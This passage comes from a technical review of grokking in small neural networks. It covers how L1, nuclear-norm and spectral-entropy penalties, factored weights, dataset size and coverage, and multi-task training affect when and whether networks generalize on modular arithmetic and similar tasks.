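The strength of the penalty might explain why the networks didn't generalize. Nanda and colleagues don't specify whether they penalized the sum of the absolute weights or their average. If it was the sum, all three strengths were probably far too high. A network with all weights at zero assigns every answer the same probability and has a loss of 4.73. At β = 1, a network can achieve a lower total of loss plus penalty only if the absolute values of its roughly 227,000 weights add up to less than 4.73. At β = 100, the limit is less than 0.05. Such a network could hardly fit its training data, let alone generalize. If the penalty was on the average,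 its pull on each weight was about 227,000 times weaker, and this explanation fails.

The architectures differed too, and no experiment has varied the strength and the architecture separately. The failed runs therefore don't show that L1 is incompatible with the Fourier algorithm.

### Why a weaker penalty means a longer wait

Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues also prove a theorem that covers a wide range of penalties. It assumes that the training loss is steep enough near the starting weights for gradient descent to find a good fit close by. If the learning rate η and the strength β are small enough, training then has two phases:

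1. The slope of the training loss is much larger than that of the penalty, so the network quickly fits its data and its weights stay close to where they started.
2. Once the fit is nearly perfect, the slope of the training loss almost vanishes. The penalty takes over and moves the weights toward the fit with the lowest penalty.

The second phase takes about d²/(ηβε) steps, where d is the distance the weights must move and ε is how far above its minimum the penalty may remain. Halving either η or β therefore doubles the number of steps. Pracher and colleagues measured the same dependence for weight decay. Too large a β can keep the network from fitting its data, as too much weight decay can.

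### When the penalty has to match the rule

Two simple tasks show that the fit with the lowest penalty isn't always the true rule. In the first, sparse recovery, a linear model has 100 unknown weights, only five of which are nonzero in the true rule. Each of the 30 training examples gives a random weighted sum of the unknowns. With 30 equations for 100 unknowns, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly.

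Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues trained this model with an L1 penalty of strength β = 10⁻⁵ and a learning rate of η = 0.1. The model first fitted the 30 examples using many small weights. L1 then slowly removed the weights that the rule doesn't need, and the error on new inputs fell long after the training error had. At these settings the penalty moves a weight by only 10⁻⁶ per step, so moving a weight by 0.1 takes 100,000 steps. Across their runs, a weaker penalty delayed generalization but reduced the final error, with the time to generalize proportional to 1/(ηβ) and the final error proportional to ηβ.

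A penalty on squared weights fails on this task. It leads to the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares, which contains only the part of the true weights that lies along the 30 measured directions. With random measurements, that part makes up 30% of the true weights' squared length on average, so 70% of the squared error of an all-zero model remains, however long training continues.

The failure can look like grokking. When the model started from large weights, weight decay produced a sudden late drop in held-out error, but the error leveled off well above zero. The error dropped because weight decay shrank the oversized starting weights, not because the model found the rule. The paper calls this "grokking without understanding", a term from earlier work by Levi and colleagues.

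In the second task, matrix completion, the model must fill in a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 2 from 70 of its 100 entries. A rank-2 matrix of this size has 36 independent numbers, so 70 entries can be enough. With a nuclear-norm penalty, the model first fitted the 70 entries and recovered the other 30 much later. The surplus singular values went to zero one after another, starting with the smallest.

L1 fails here too, unless the matrix is also extremely sparse. Each entry of the matrix is a separate weight, and nothing in the training data constrains the 30 hidden entries, so L1 and weight decay both set them to zero. The nuclear norm ties the entries together, because a wrong value in one entry adds a new pattern to the matrix.

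The three-weight model from the discussion of weight decay is a smaller example of the same thing. Its training example is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and weight decay moves its weights from (3, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). L1 penalizes these two solutions equally, because the absolute values add up to 3 in every perfect fit without negative weights. It therefore leaves the model at whichever of these fits the model reaches first. From (4, −1, 0), for example, L1 removes the negative weight and stops at (3, 0, 0).

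A less symmetrical training example breaks the tie. Suppose the inputs are 2, 1 and 1:

| True rule | Training answer | Fit with the smallest L1 | Fit with the smallest sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x₁, weights (3, 0, 0) | 6 | (3, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 1) |
| x₁ + x₂ + x₃, weights (1, 1, 1) | 4 | (2, 0, 0) | (1.33, 0.67, 0.67) |

If the rule uses only the first input, L1 finds it from a single example and weight decay doesn't. If the rule is addition, both are wrong, but weight decay comes much closer. L1 succeeds in the first case only because the first input is the largest in the example. With inputs 1, 2 and 1, it would put all the weight on the second input, and only further examples could correct that.

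The condition on weight decay therefore applies to other penalties too. Each leads to the rule only if the rule has the lowest penalty of all the solutions that fit the training data. A rule can meet this condition under several penalties at once, and modular addition seems to do so when there is enough data. If a network uses five frequencies, its lookup table has low rank because it needs only ten independent patterns, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. The network can also store those patterns in ten columns and leave the other columns at zero, which makes the table fairly sparse.

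Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues found that the penalties also behaved similarly on other tasks. These included training a ReLU network with 500 hidden neurons to copy another network from 100 examples, and learning handwritten digits from 1,000 images. L1, the nuclear norm and squared weights all led to delayed generalization, and the delay grew as ηβ fell.

### Depth in place of a penalty

Adding layers can have the same effect as a sparsity penalty. In one version of the sparse-recovery task, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues wrote each of the 100 weights as a product of several factors and trained the factors. The model can still represent the same functions, but gradient descent takes a different path through them. With small starting values and no penalty, the factored model recovered the sparse rule, which the version with a single factor could not do. Versions with more factors needed fewer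 training examples but longer training.

A model with two equal factors shows why. If w = u², a small step that changes u changes w at a rate of

4w × (the downhill slope of the loss in w).

A weight of 1 moves a thousand times faster than a weight of 0.001 when the slope of the loss is the same for both. Weights that help early grow quickly and fit the data before the others have moved far from zero.

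Factoring the weights also changes the effect of weight decay. If w = uv, decay penalizes u² + v². For a given w, this sum is smallest when u and v are equally large, where it equals 2|w|, so decay on the factors is an L1 penalty on their product. With three factors the smallest penalty is 3|w|^(2/3), which favors sparsity even more strongly. For example, a single weight of 1 has a penalty of 3, while two weights of 0.5 have a total penalty of 3.78. This fits another result from the sparse-recovery experiments, in which large starting weights and a little weight decay led to real grokking with more than two factors, but only to the misleading drop in the single-factor model.

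The same arithmetic applies to matrices. If W is the product of two matrices, the smallest possible sum of their squared entries is twice the nuclear norm of W. Weight decay on two successive linear layers therefore penalizes the nuclear norm of their product, which favors low rank. This may partly explain why the three penalties behave very differently in single-layer models but similarly in networks with hidden layers.

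The argument about factors also applies to each ReLU neuron, because a neuron computes the same thing if its input weights double and its output weights halve. If a neuron has one input weight and one output weight, its contribution is their product. Under weight decay, the lowest penalty for a total contribution of 1 is 2, whether it comes from one neuron or is split equally between two. Weight decay by itself therefore doesn't favor spreading the work over many neurons, contrary to Nanda and colleagues' suggestion. Under L1, the lowest penalty is 2 for one neuron and 2.83 for two, so L1 favors fewer neurons. That could interfere with the Fourier algorithm, which needs several neurons per frequency to cancel unwanted terms, but a weak L1 penalty would still leave the neurons that the fit requires.

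### A sparse circuit without a sparsity penalty

In *A Tale of Two Circuits*, Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023) saw weight decay produce a very sparse solution without an L1 penalty. Their network received 40 numbers, each 1 or −1, and had to give the product of three of them without being told which three. The network had 1,000 hidden ReLU neurons and grokked when trained on 1,000 examples.

Merrill and colleagues counted the neurons a network needed by removing neurons, starting with those with the smallest input weights, until removing another would have changed a prediction. The network needed a large share of its neurons while it was memorizing, but the number fell by orders of magnitude when it began to generalize. In five runs, the final networks needed 6, 6, 6, 8 and 8 neurons.

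These numbers suggest how the networks compute the answer. Three inputs have 2³ = 8 combinations of signs, so a network can use one neuron to recognize each. Merrill and colleagues also constructed a version that works with six neurons. None of the runs found an even sparser solution that uses four.

They then traced the surviving neurons back through training. These neurons were on average about as large as the rest until shortly before the network generalized, when they grew rapidly and the others shrank. Soon afterward, the few large neurons could reproduce the full network's predictions on their own, and the remaining neurons could do so less and less well. The paper describes this as competition between a dense memorizing subnetwork and a sparse generalizing one.

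The growth and the change in predictions happened together, so one plausibly caused the other, but the experiment didn't interfere with the growth to test this. The pattern fits the arithmetic of factors, in which weight decay acts like an L1 penalty on each neuron's contribution. It also resembles Wang and colleagues' addition network, in which weight decay shrank most neurons while a few grew.

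### Shrinking a circuit that already generalizes

L1 can also simplify a network after it has learned the rule. *MINAR* (He, Jenne and colleagues, 2026) studies a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between points. The network had to find the shortest distance from a starting point to every point at most two links away.

The Bellman-Ford algorithm finds shortest distances by repeating one step. For each point, it adds each neighbor's current distance to the length of the link between them and keeps the smallest sum. The network had two layers, one for each repetition, and taking the minimum over neighbors was built into both, so it only had to learn the addition. The training set had a few graphs with up to six points, and the test set had hundreds of graphs with up to 200 points.

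With an L1 penalty, the network generalized after about 1,000 epochs, at almost the same time as it fitted the training data, so there was no grokking delay. L1 kept simplifying the network long after that. In the finished network, 10 of the 18,240 connections on their own gave a test error of 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing those ten raised the error above 21,000.

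The ten connections didn't work on their own until about epoch 3,000. At epoch 1,000, a circuit that generalized already existed, but it was much larger. In a different setup, the smallest circuit appeared only after about 18,000 epochs.

He, Jenne and colleagues found that the early circuit needed the extra connections, so they were not left over from memorization. Further training replaced that circuit with a more compact version of the same computation. In this case L1 strongly affected how small the circuit became, but had little effect on when the network generalized.

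The result depends on how well the task suits the penalty, and few other tasks have an architecture with so much of the solution already built in. This architecture can run two steps of Bellman-Ford with ten weights. According to He, Jenne and colleagues, Nerem and colleagues proved in 2025 that a network of this design must learn the algorithm if it is trained with L1 on a suitable small set of graphs.

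### Measuring and penalizing complexity

Sparsity and low rank are only two ways for a network to be simple. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024) tried to measure simplicity in general. They start from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given piece of data. A million 1s have low complexity because a very short program can print them, while a million random digits have high complexity because no program can do much better than list them.

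No procedure can compute this length for all data, but any compressed file gives an upper limit, since the file and its decompressor together reproduce the original. Compressing a network's weights directly gives a useless limit, however. Much of what the weights contain is random detail from the starting values and the training process, and random detail doesn't compress. DeMoss and colleagues therefore remove as much detail as they can first:

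1. They replace each weight matrix with one of lower rank by dropping its smallest singular values, if that saves space. A 512 × 128 matrix has 65,536 entries, but a rank-10 version needs only about 6,400 numbers.
2. They round all the numbers to multiples of a fixed step.
3. They check that the training loss has changed by less than a set limit.
4. They compress the result with bzip2, a standard file compressor.

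A search program repeats this with different ranks and rounding steps and keeps the smallest file. The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from simpler methods. The main experiments allowed a loss of up to 1, a loose limit at which the network gives the correct answer a probability of about 37%. Stricter and looser limits changed the size of the files but not the overall pattern.

They applied the method to small transformers learning addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. The regularized networks' complexity rose as they memorized and fell as they generalized. Without regularization, the networks never generalized and their complexity generally stayed high.

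DeMoss and colleagues then turned part of this measure into a penalty. For each weight matrix, they divide the singular values by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and compute the spectral entropy

H = −Σ σ̄ᵢ log σ̄ᵢ,

where σ̄ᵢ are the rescaled values. The exponential of H is the effective rank. If ten singular values are equal, the effective rank is 10. If three singular values are 8, 1 and 1, the effective rank is only 1.9, because one pattern dominates. Unlike the nuclear norm, this penalty stays the same when all the weights double. It acts on how evenly the strength is spread over the patterns, and not on the total.

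The entropy penalty was combined with ordinary weight decay, at λ = 1 in AdamW, and with random noise in the weights, which stops a network from storing information in fine differences between them. If differences of 0.01 matter, a weight between 0 and 1 can take about 100 distinguishable values, which is 6.6 bits. Halving the range saves one bit, while making the noise ten times larger saves 3.3 bits. Weight decay limits only the range, so a network can have small weights and still be complex.

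Networks trained with weight decay alone also grokked on all four operations. Adding the entropy penalty and the noise produced networks with lower effective rank and smaller compressed files. DeMoss and colleagues used both additions together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. The design of the comparison also favors their method, because the complexity measure works by lowering the rank and rounding the weights, while the entropy penalty already lowers the rank and the noise makes the weights easier to round.

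The networks remained far from the shortest description of their data. Each answer modulo 113 carries about 6.8 bits, so the roughly 2,550 training answers for addition take up about 2.2 kilobytes. A transformer of this size takes up about 900 kilobytes uncompressed. Even compressed to a fortieth of that, it would be about ten times the size of the list of training answers. DeMoss and colleagues also calculated an upper bound on each network's error on new data from its complexity and the size of the training set. Their regularizer lowered the bound the most, but for every network it was still too high to rule out any error rate.

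## The amount and coverage of training data

More training data can favor the rule much as a penalty does. A network that stores answers needs extra weight for each new example, but one that computes the rule already gets the example right, so its weights can stay as they are.

### The critical dataset size

Varma and colleagues predict how the amount of training data affects circuit efficiency, the size of a circuit's output for a given weight norm. They compare a network trained on D examples with one trained on the same examples plus one more. If the first network answers the extra example correctly, adding it barely changes the loss, and training should lead to the same logits and weight norm. If the first network gets it wrong, the second needs a larger weight norm to correct the error. A memorizing circuit should therefore become less efficient as D grows, while a rule circuit's efficiency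 should stay the same.

With fewer than five training examples, for instance, a circuit that stores the answers is almost certainly more efficient than one that computes the rule. At some larger dataset size, which Varma and colleagues call the critical dataset size, the two circuits become equally efficient. Weight decay favors the rule above this size and stored answers below it. If a task has few possible inputs, even a dataset containing all of them may be smaller than the critical size.

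Their idealized model also shows how the balance shifts. Let P be the weight norm that a circuit needs for a logit of 1, and let κ describe how fast logits grow with the weights, as in the earlier discussion of circuit efficiency. For κ below 2, training settles where

(rule logit) / (memorized logit) = (P_mem / P_rule)^(2κ/(2 − κ)).

Suppose, for illustration, that the squared norm of the memorizing circuit is proportional to D and that κ = 1.2. The rule circuit is then 2.8 times as strong as the memorizing circuit at twice the critical size, and about a third as strong at half the critical size.

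The strength of weight decay doesn't appear in this formula because it multiplies the penalties on both circuits equally. The theory therefore predicts the same critical size for any nonzero weight decay, assuming κ is the same for both circuits.

Varma and colleagues' efficiency measurements, described earlier, fit this account because only the memorizing networks needed larger weights as the number of examples grew. The large differences between seeds may arise because some sets of key frequencies are more efficient than others, which would make the critical size vary from run to run.

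### Ungrokking

The theory implies that a network can lose a rule it has already learned, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. If further training uses fewer examples than the critical size, stored answers become the more efficient solution, and weight decay should favor them.

In one experiment, researchers first trained transformers on the whole addition table modulo 113, then continued training on a subset of the 12,769 pairs. They tried seven subset sizes, from 390 to 1,494 pairs, with ten seeds each. On the smallest subsets, accuracy on pairs outside the subset fell to nearly zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%. With subsets of 800 to 1,000 pairs, some networks settled at about 70% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

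Removing training examples was enough to make these networks forget, without the new examples that often cause neural networks to forget old tasks. The results were nearly the same for different strengths of weight decay, as the theory predicts. Networks also ungrokked on nine other tasks, and on most of them accuracy dropped at the same subset size regardless of decay strength.

### Semi-grokking

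Near the critical dataset size, the two circuits should be about equally strong, so a network trained from scratch might generalize only partly, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They looked for it by training 200 networks, ten at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 pairs. At least six ended with clearly intermediate held-out accuracy. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully.

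One network, trained on 1,532 pairs (12% of the table), reached about 55% held-out accuracy after 8 million epochs and stayed there for another 10 million. Its weight norm then dropped suddenly and its accuracy rose to 100%. Varma and colleagues suspect that training had found a more efficient version of the rule, and they expect that many of the semi-grokking networks would have generalized fully with more training. Semi-grokking may therefore be a long plateau before full generalization, which makes it weaker evidence for the theory than ungrokking.

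The starting point mattered too. One network trained from scratch reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the ungrokking networks needed for the same accuracy. In a related comparison on small datasets, networks that started with the rule already learned always ended with a lower training loss than networks trained from scratch, so training from scratch had not found the best available solution. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is an oversimplification, because the outcome also depends on which circuits training finds. Network size matters as well, since larger networks generalized from less data in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024).

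### Training fraction and training time

Above the critical size, networks generalize sooner with more data. Power and colleagues measured this for products in the group S₅, with seven seeds per training fraction and up to 500,000 steps. When they trained on 25% to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of the data increased the median time to generalize by 40% to 50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes generalization take five to eight times as long. The time needed to fit the training data stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps and tended to fall as the dataset shrank, so the increase came entirely from the delay between fitting the training data and generalizing.

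Nanda and colleagues varied the fraction of input pairs used to train networks on addition modulo 113. With 10% or 20%, the networks did not generalize within 40,000 epochs. With 30% to 50%, they grokked, and more data made them grok sooner. With 60% or more, they generalized immediately.

The networks trained on 20% of the pairs probably failed to generalize because training stopped too soon. That fraction is 2,554 pairs, more than Varma and colleagues used in any of their semi-grokking runs. Varma and colleagues trained a network with almost the same architecture and training settings on 1,532 pairs, and it generalized after about 18 million epochs, 450 times Nanda and colleagues' limit.

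Reported minimum training fractions often depend on how long the networks were trained. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) notes that the critical amount of data is hard to determine because networks take so long to grok near it. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) uses "critical" to mean the smallest dataset from which a network generalized during the experiment. On modular addition, the time to generalize fell from 3,500 steps at that size to 500 with more data, which is about the time needed to fit the training examples.

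Kataria found a weaker dependence. Among runs that generalized, the time to generalize was proportional to the training fraction to the power −2.04, so doubling the fraction cut the time to about a quarter. The exponent was similar for addition (−1.95) and division (−2.12). By this formula, reducing the fraction from 30% to 25% would increase the time by only 45%. However, Kataria tested no fraction below 30%, and the fit excludes runs that never generalized. The formula also gives a finite time for every fraction above zero, so it can't hold down to a critical size.

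In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that the weight norm networks have when they generalize on addition modulo 59 stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training fraction rose from 30% to 65%. More data thus seems to affect how soon a network reaches this norm, but hardly affects the norm itself.

### Larger and smaller primes

Nanda and colleagues also trained their one-layer transformer on other primes:

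| Prime | Training fraction | Training pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 30% | 843 | Generalized at decay 5 but not at decay 1 |
| 113 | 20% | 2,554 | Did not generalize within 40,000 epochs |
| 113 | 30% | 3,831 | Grokked |
| 113 | 60% | 7,661 | Generalized immediately |
| 401 | 10% | 16,080 | Did not generalize |
| 401 | 20% | 32,160 | Generalized immediately |

Neither the number of pairs nor the training fraction alone predicts these results. For p = 401, 16,080 pairs were too few, but fewer than a quarter as many were enough for p = 113. A fraction of 20% was enough for p = 401 but not for p = 113 in the time allowed.

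Networks trained on 30% of the table for p = 401 generalized immediately at every weight decay strength from 0.3 to 8. Circuit efficiency can explain why they ended up with the rule, but not why they skipped memorization. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, suggest that memorizing a large table takes longer than learning the rule.

Researchers trained small transformers on half of the division table modulo various primes and measured how long the same networks took to memorize an equal amount of random data. Memorization took about 12 × e^(11.1f) epochs, where f is the share of the network's storage capacity that the data would fill. This is about 37 epochs for data that fill a tenth of the capacity and about 3,100 for data that fill half of it.

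Networks tended to generalize without a delay when memorizing would have been slower than generalizing. Based on experiments with primes up to 139, Song and Ye predicted that no network size would consistently grok, or generalize after a delay, above p ≈ 168. At p = 197 and p = 199, no size they tried produced a delay in all ten seeds. More data can therefore work against memorization by making stored answers both less efficient and slower to learn.

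The largest comparison across primes found a nearly constant threshold for the training fraction. Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, trained a two-layer transformer on 13 primes and ten training fractions, with 50 seeds for each combination. They measured how strongly the network's internal activity on held-out pairs was concentrated in five directions, rather than measuring accuracy. The activity became concentrated at a training fraction of about 39% for all the primes, and at about 42% in a finer sweep with primes up to 397.

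This seems to conflict with Nanda and colleagues' networks, which generalized from 20% of the table for p = 401. The architectures and measures differed, but Bi and colleagues' step limit may also have mattered. They trained for 40,000 steps with 512 pairs per step. When the training set is 40% of the table, that is about 4,000 passes through it for a prime like 113, but only 325 for p = 397. With more steps, the larger primes might have needed a smaller fraction.

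*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that a network whose internal features stay fixed can't generalize on modular addition unless it trains on a constant fraction of the table, however large the prime. This limit doesn't apply to networks that learn new features during training.

### Does decay strength change the critical size?

For p = 53, networks trained on the same 843 pairs learned the rule at λ = 5 but not at λ = 1. This fits Varma and colleagues' prediction only if the networks at λ = 1 were just slow to generalize.

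Several results make that plausible:

- Networks trained near the critical size can take millions of epochs to generalize, and 843 pairs may be close to it. For p = 113, some networks lost part of an already learned rule at about that size, although the critical size for p = 53 may be different.
- Weaker decay lengthens the wait. Going from λ = 5 to λ = 1 makes it 2.8 times as long by Kataria's estimate, and five times as long if the time is inversely proportional to λ, as Pracher and colleagues found. A network that generalizes shortly before the time limit at λ = 5 would then miss it at λ = 1.
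- Truong and colleagues' networks generalized at λ = 1 on 30% of the table for p = 59, which is only about 1,040 pairs. Their architecture was simpler, but a small prime and ordinary decay clearly don't rule out generalization.

Truong and colleagues also found that networks took longer to generalize when their weight norm was held above the value it usually has at generalization. Each additional 10% of norm roughly doubled the wait, so some networks reached the time limit before generalizing and seemed unable to do so.

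Limited training time is therefore the likelier explanation, but the published runs don't prove it. An ungrokking experiment could settle the question by taking a network that had generalized at λ = 5 and continuing to train it on the same 843 pairs at λ = 1. If the network kept the rule, the earlier runs probably failed because they needed more training. If it ungrokked, the critical size would depend on weight decay.

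### When more data slows learning

Once there is enough data to generalize, adding more doesn't always speed up learning. So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found an exception in a task from genetics, the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm for comparing two strings of DNA letters. The algorithm fills in a table of scores, and each entry is the largest of three numbers:

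- the entry diagonally above and to the left, plus 5 if the two letters match or minus 4 if they don't
- the entry above, minus 5
- the entry to the left, minus 5

The transformers received two strings of five letters and had to produce the whole 6 × 6 table without an error. In these experiments, So and colleagues used 200 to 100,000 training examples and up to 50,000 updates, with 160 examples per update. Networks needed the fewest updates to reach high held-out accuracy when trained on an intermediate number of examples. With the largest datasets, they needed more updates both to fit the training data and to generalize. The same slowdown occurred in multiplication with written-out intermediate steps, but not when networks multiplied three-digit numbers directly.

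The first of two causes that So and colleagues propose is that a larger dataset contains more individual details to fit. When they added four random digits to each answer, digits that a network could only memorize, larger datasets took longer to fit.

The second cause is accidental patterns in small samples, which can help a network start learning. So and colleagues tested this on Rule 90, which updates a row of 0s and 1s. Each cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbors is 1. In random rows, neither neighbor alone predicts the result, so the network has to combine them from the start. In a small sample, however, one neighbor usually correlates slightly with the result by chance, and this correlation weakens as the sample grows.

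They strengthened the effect by training on rows with 13 to 15 ones among 20 cells. In a row with 14 ones, a cell has a 74% chance of becoming 1 if its left neighbor is 0, and a 32% chance if that neighbor is 1. With larger datasets, this biased training greatly reduced the number of updates needed to reach 98% accuracy on ordinary random rows. In a separate test, removing the accidental patterns from a training set of 2,000 rows made it slower to fit. Both changes also altered other properties of the data. So and colleagues have not measured such patterns in the DNA task.

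In *Less Data, Faster Training*, Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026) report similar speedups from small datasets across several algorithmic tasks, architectures and optimizers. They attribute the speedups to sampling biases, which they say help the layers grow in suitable proportions.

The slowdown concerns the number of updates, not which solution the network reaches. In 50,000 updates, a network sees each of 5,000 examples 1,600 times, but each of 100,000 examples only 80 times. When So and colleagues counted passes through the data instead of updates, networks needed fewer passes on larger datasets. A larger dataset can therefore leave a network further from the rule after a fixed number of updates, which doesn't contradict the critical dataset size.

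### Which examples the training set contains

Training sets of the same size can also differ in how well they cover a task. *Grokking modular arithmetic* suggests that choosing the training pairs deliberately rather than at random would lower the critical amount of data.

*Controlling Grokking with Nonlinearity and Data Symmetry* (2024) describes networks trained on addition modulo 53, using a table that included only one order of each pair, such as 3 + 8 but not 8 + 3. The networks reached at most 85% held-out accuracy when trained on half of this smaller table, but they generalized when trained on 80% of it.

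A random half of the full table contains about 75% of the pairs in at least one order. If the network treats both orders as the same, that is nearly as much coverage as 80% of the one-order table, which would explain why half of the full table is enough and half of the one-order table isn't. But the one-order table also provides fewer training examples, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of coverage from that of quantity. Power and colleagues also found that operations in which order doesn't matter tend to need less data than similar ones in which it does.

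*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* measures coverage on harder tasks with four digits as input. Its small network had to compute formulas such as ab + cd modulo a small number. There are 10,000 possible inputs. A run counts as generalizing if held-out accuracy reaches 70%:

| Task | 5% coverage | 10% | 20% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab + cd mod 7 | 0 of 3 runs | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
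| ab + cd mod 9 | not tested | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| ab + cd mod 10 | not tested | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| (a + b)(c + d) mod 10 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

These thresholds are rough because each rests on only three to five runs, and tiny numerical differences can change a run's outcome. In another experiment with this network, changing the number of processor threads, which affects only how the computer rounds sums, reversed the outcome for 49 of 300 seeds, although the share of runs that generalized hardly changed.

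A larger test with ten seeds confirmed that the modulus mattered more than the formula. With 2,000 training examples, all ten runs generalized on both formulas modulo 8. Modulo 10, only four runs generalized on the first formula and three on the second. With 3,000 examples, nearly all runs generalized on every task.

The paper attributes this to the number of possible answers, but a smaller modulus also makes more inputs equivalent. Modulo 7, for example, the digits 1 and 8 have the same effect. At 10% coverage, about 39% of held-out inputs are equivalent to some training input modulo 7, compared with none modulo 10. Coverage may therefore explain part of the apparent effect of the modulus. Neither explanation fits the results on ab + c with 30% coverage, where all ten runs generalized modulo 6 and none did modulo 5.

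### Splitting one large table into two small ones

The same study compared a single network with a pipeline of specialists on ab + cd modulo 10. In the pipeline, one network computed the two products and another added them. Both approaches had 160 training examples in total. A third approach trained a single network to write out both products before the answer. With a weight decay of 0.1, the results were:

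| Approach | Training examples | Runs that generalized | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 160 full problems | 0 of 10 | 21% |
| Single network that writes out the products | 160 full problems | 0 of 10 | 31% |
| Pipeline | 80 products and 80 sums | 10 of 10 | 89% |

The pipeline's 80 products and 80 sums each cover 80% of a table with 100 entries, while 160 full problems cover 1.6% of the 10,000 possible inputs. Both cases use 160 examples, so quantity can't explain the difference. The single network could also learn the task with enough data, and in the runs above it generalized every time at 40% coverage.

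High coverage can raise the pipeline's accuracy without making its networks learn rules, because stored answers are enough for most problems when a training set covers 80% of a small table. With one seed, the pipeline got 97% of problems right when the adding network had trained on the required sum, but only 10% when it hadn't. With another seed, the figures were 98% and 99%, so that adding network had learned the rule.

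The paper concludes from the third approach that coverage made the difference, since writing out the products didn't help. But 160 random problems include about 80 of the 100 possible products of a and b, and a similar number for c and d. So the single network saw about as many different products as the multiplication specialist did, yet got both products right on only 31% of held-out problems.

It also had to learn that the first product doesn't depend on c and d. With so few examples, a network can use those two digits to tell the training problems apart, much as Pearce and colleagues' memorizing network used its 27 irrelevant digits. The specialist received only the two digits it needed. The important factor is therefore how well the examples cover the inputs that the network receives, and removing irrelevant inputs can improve this coverage without adding examples.

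## Training on several tasks at once

Training one network on several tasks can push it toward computing rules rather than storing answers if the rules can share a representation. For example, storing the answers to one task might take a squared weight norm of 10, while computing its rule takes 12, of which 8 goes into representing the input numbers. Weight decay then favors storing the answers. If a second task with the same requirements can use the same representation, storing both sets of answers takes 20, but computing both rules takes only 8 + 4 + 4 = 16, so weight decay favors the rules. Extra tasks may also favor rules by leaving less of the network's limited capacity for stored answers.

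Both arguments can fail. If the tasks share nothing, the total penalty is 24 for two rules and still 20 for two sets of stored answers. An added task that follows no rule also leaves less capacity for learning the rule in the other task, because it has no shorter solution that would free the capacity it uses.

### Tasks that share building blocks

*Small Models, Smarter Learning* (Both, Hoover and colleagues, 2025) measured how large a transformer has to be to learn an operation alone and together with others. The networks evaluated nested expressions such as max(3, min(7, 4, 9)) and wrote out the intermediate steps. The operations included maximum, median, sum and product modulo n, and an alternating sum that adds and subtracts in turn. Each test expression contained a combination of three numbers that never occurred in training. The paper defined the required size as the size at which accuracy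 reaches 80% of its highest level.

| Operation to learn | Added operations | Effect on the required size |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, non-prime modulus | Product | 3.6 times smaller |
| Sum, prime modulus | Product | No clear change |
| Product, even with a prime modulus | Maximum | 3.3 times smaller |
| Product, prime modulus | Sum and maximum | 1.3 times larger |
| Sum | Alternating sum | No reduction |

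The difference between prime and non-prime moduli comes from divisors. Modulo 20, the parity of two numbers determines the parity of both their sum and their product, so a representation that separates even from odd numbers helps with both operations. Modulo 19, the parity of two numbers doesn't determine the parity of their sum, because two even numbers can have an odd sum, as in 10 + 10 = 1. Networks trained on products with a non-prime modulus grouped the numbers by their remainders for the divisors of the modulus. Networks trained on both sums and products also showed this grouping, while those trained on sums alone showed little of it.

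The alternating sum is a more surprising failure, because the Fourier algorithm could use the same angles for adding and subtracting. But networks trained on the alternating sum represented numbers differently from those trained on the sum, and networks trained on both lost the structure of each. For joint training to help, therefore, a shared solution must exist and also be easy to find. Maximum and product are easier than the sum, so a network can learn them early and then reuse what it learned. In one mixture, the network learned the maximum first, then the median, and the sum only after its number representation had become orderly.

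Two further experiments support this explanation. In the first, Both and colleagues started a network on sums and products and gradually removed the products. It reached over 95% accuracy on sums, whereas a network of the same size trained only on sums stayed near 15%. In the second, they shuffled the answers in the addition table, which removed all arithmetic structure. Adding maximum and median to the training now made the table harder to learn. The paper gives the mixed networks' accuracy on the shuffled table as both 20% and 60%, but either figure is well below that of networks trained on the shuffled table alone.

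High accuracy on held-out expressions doesn't prove that a network in this set-up has learned a rule for addition, because large enough networks also answered them correctly with the shuffled table, which has no rule. Those networks must have stored the table and looked up one step at a time. The ordinary sum on its own was slightly harder to learn than the shuffled one, which suggests that networks trained only on sums were storing them too. The reduction in size and the orderly representations are better evidence that mixed training led to a different solution.

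The effect also appears in tasks that don't involve numbers. Both and colleagues trained networks to combine rearrangements of six objects in two separate groups of three. Adding tasks that combined rearrangements of only one group cut the network size required by a factor of five to six, although one comparison in the paper shows a smaller reduction, from 1,900 parameters to 1,100.

### Grokking several operations together

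Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers on addition and multiplication modulo 97 together. The tasks shared every layer except the output layer, which was separate for each task. A second series of experiments added a third task, x² + y². The networks trained on half of each task's input pairs, using AdamW with six strengths of weight decay and three seeds per strength.

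With weight decay, all the networks trained on several tasks eventually generalized on every task, but they took much longer than networks trained on one. At λ = 1, networks trained on one operation generalized after 2,000 to 3,700 steps, those trained on two after 9,700 to 16,100, and those trained on three after 13,100 to 26,400. If the other settings were the same, training a separate network for each operation would have taken fewer steps in total.

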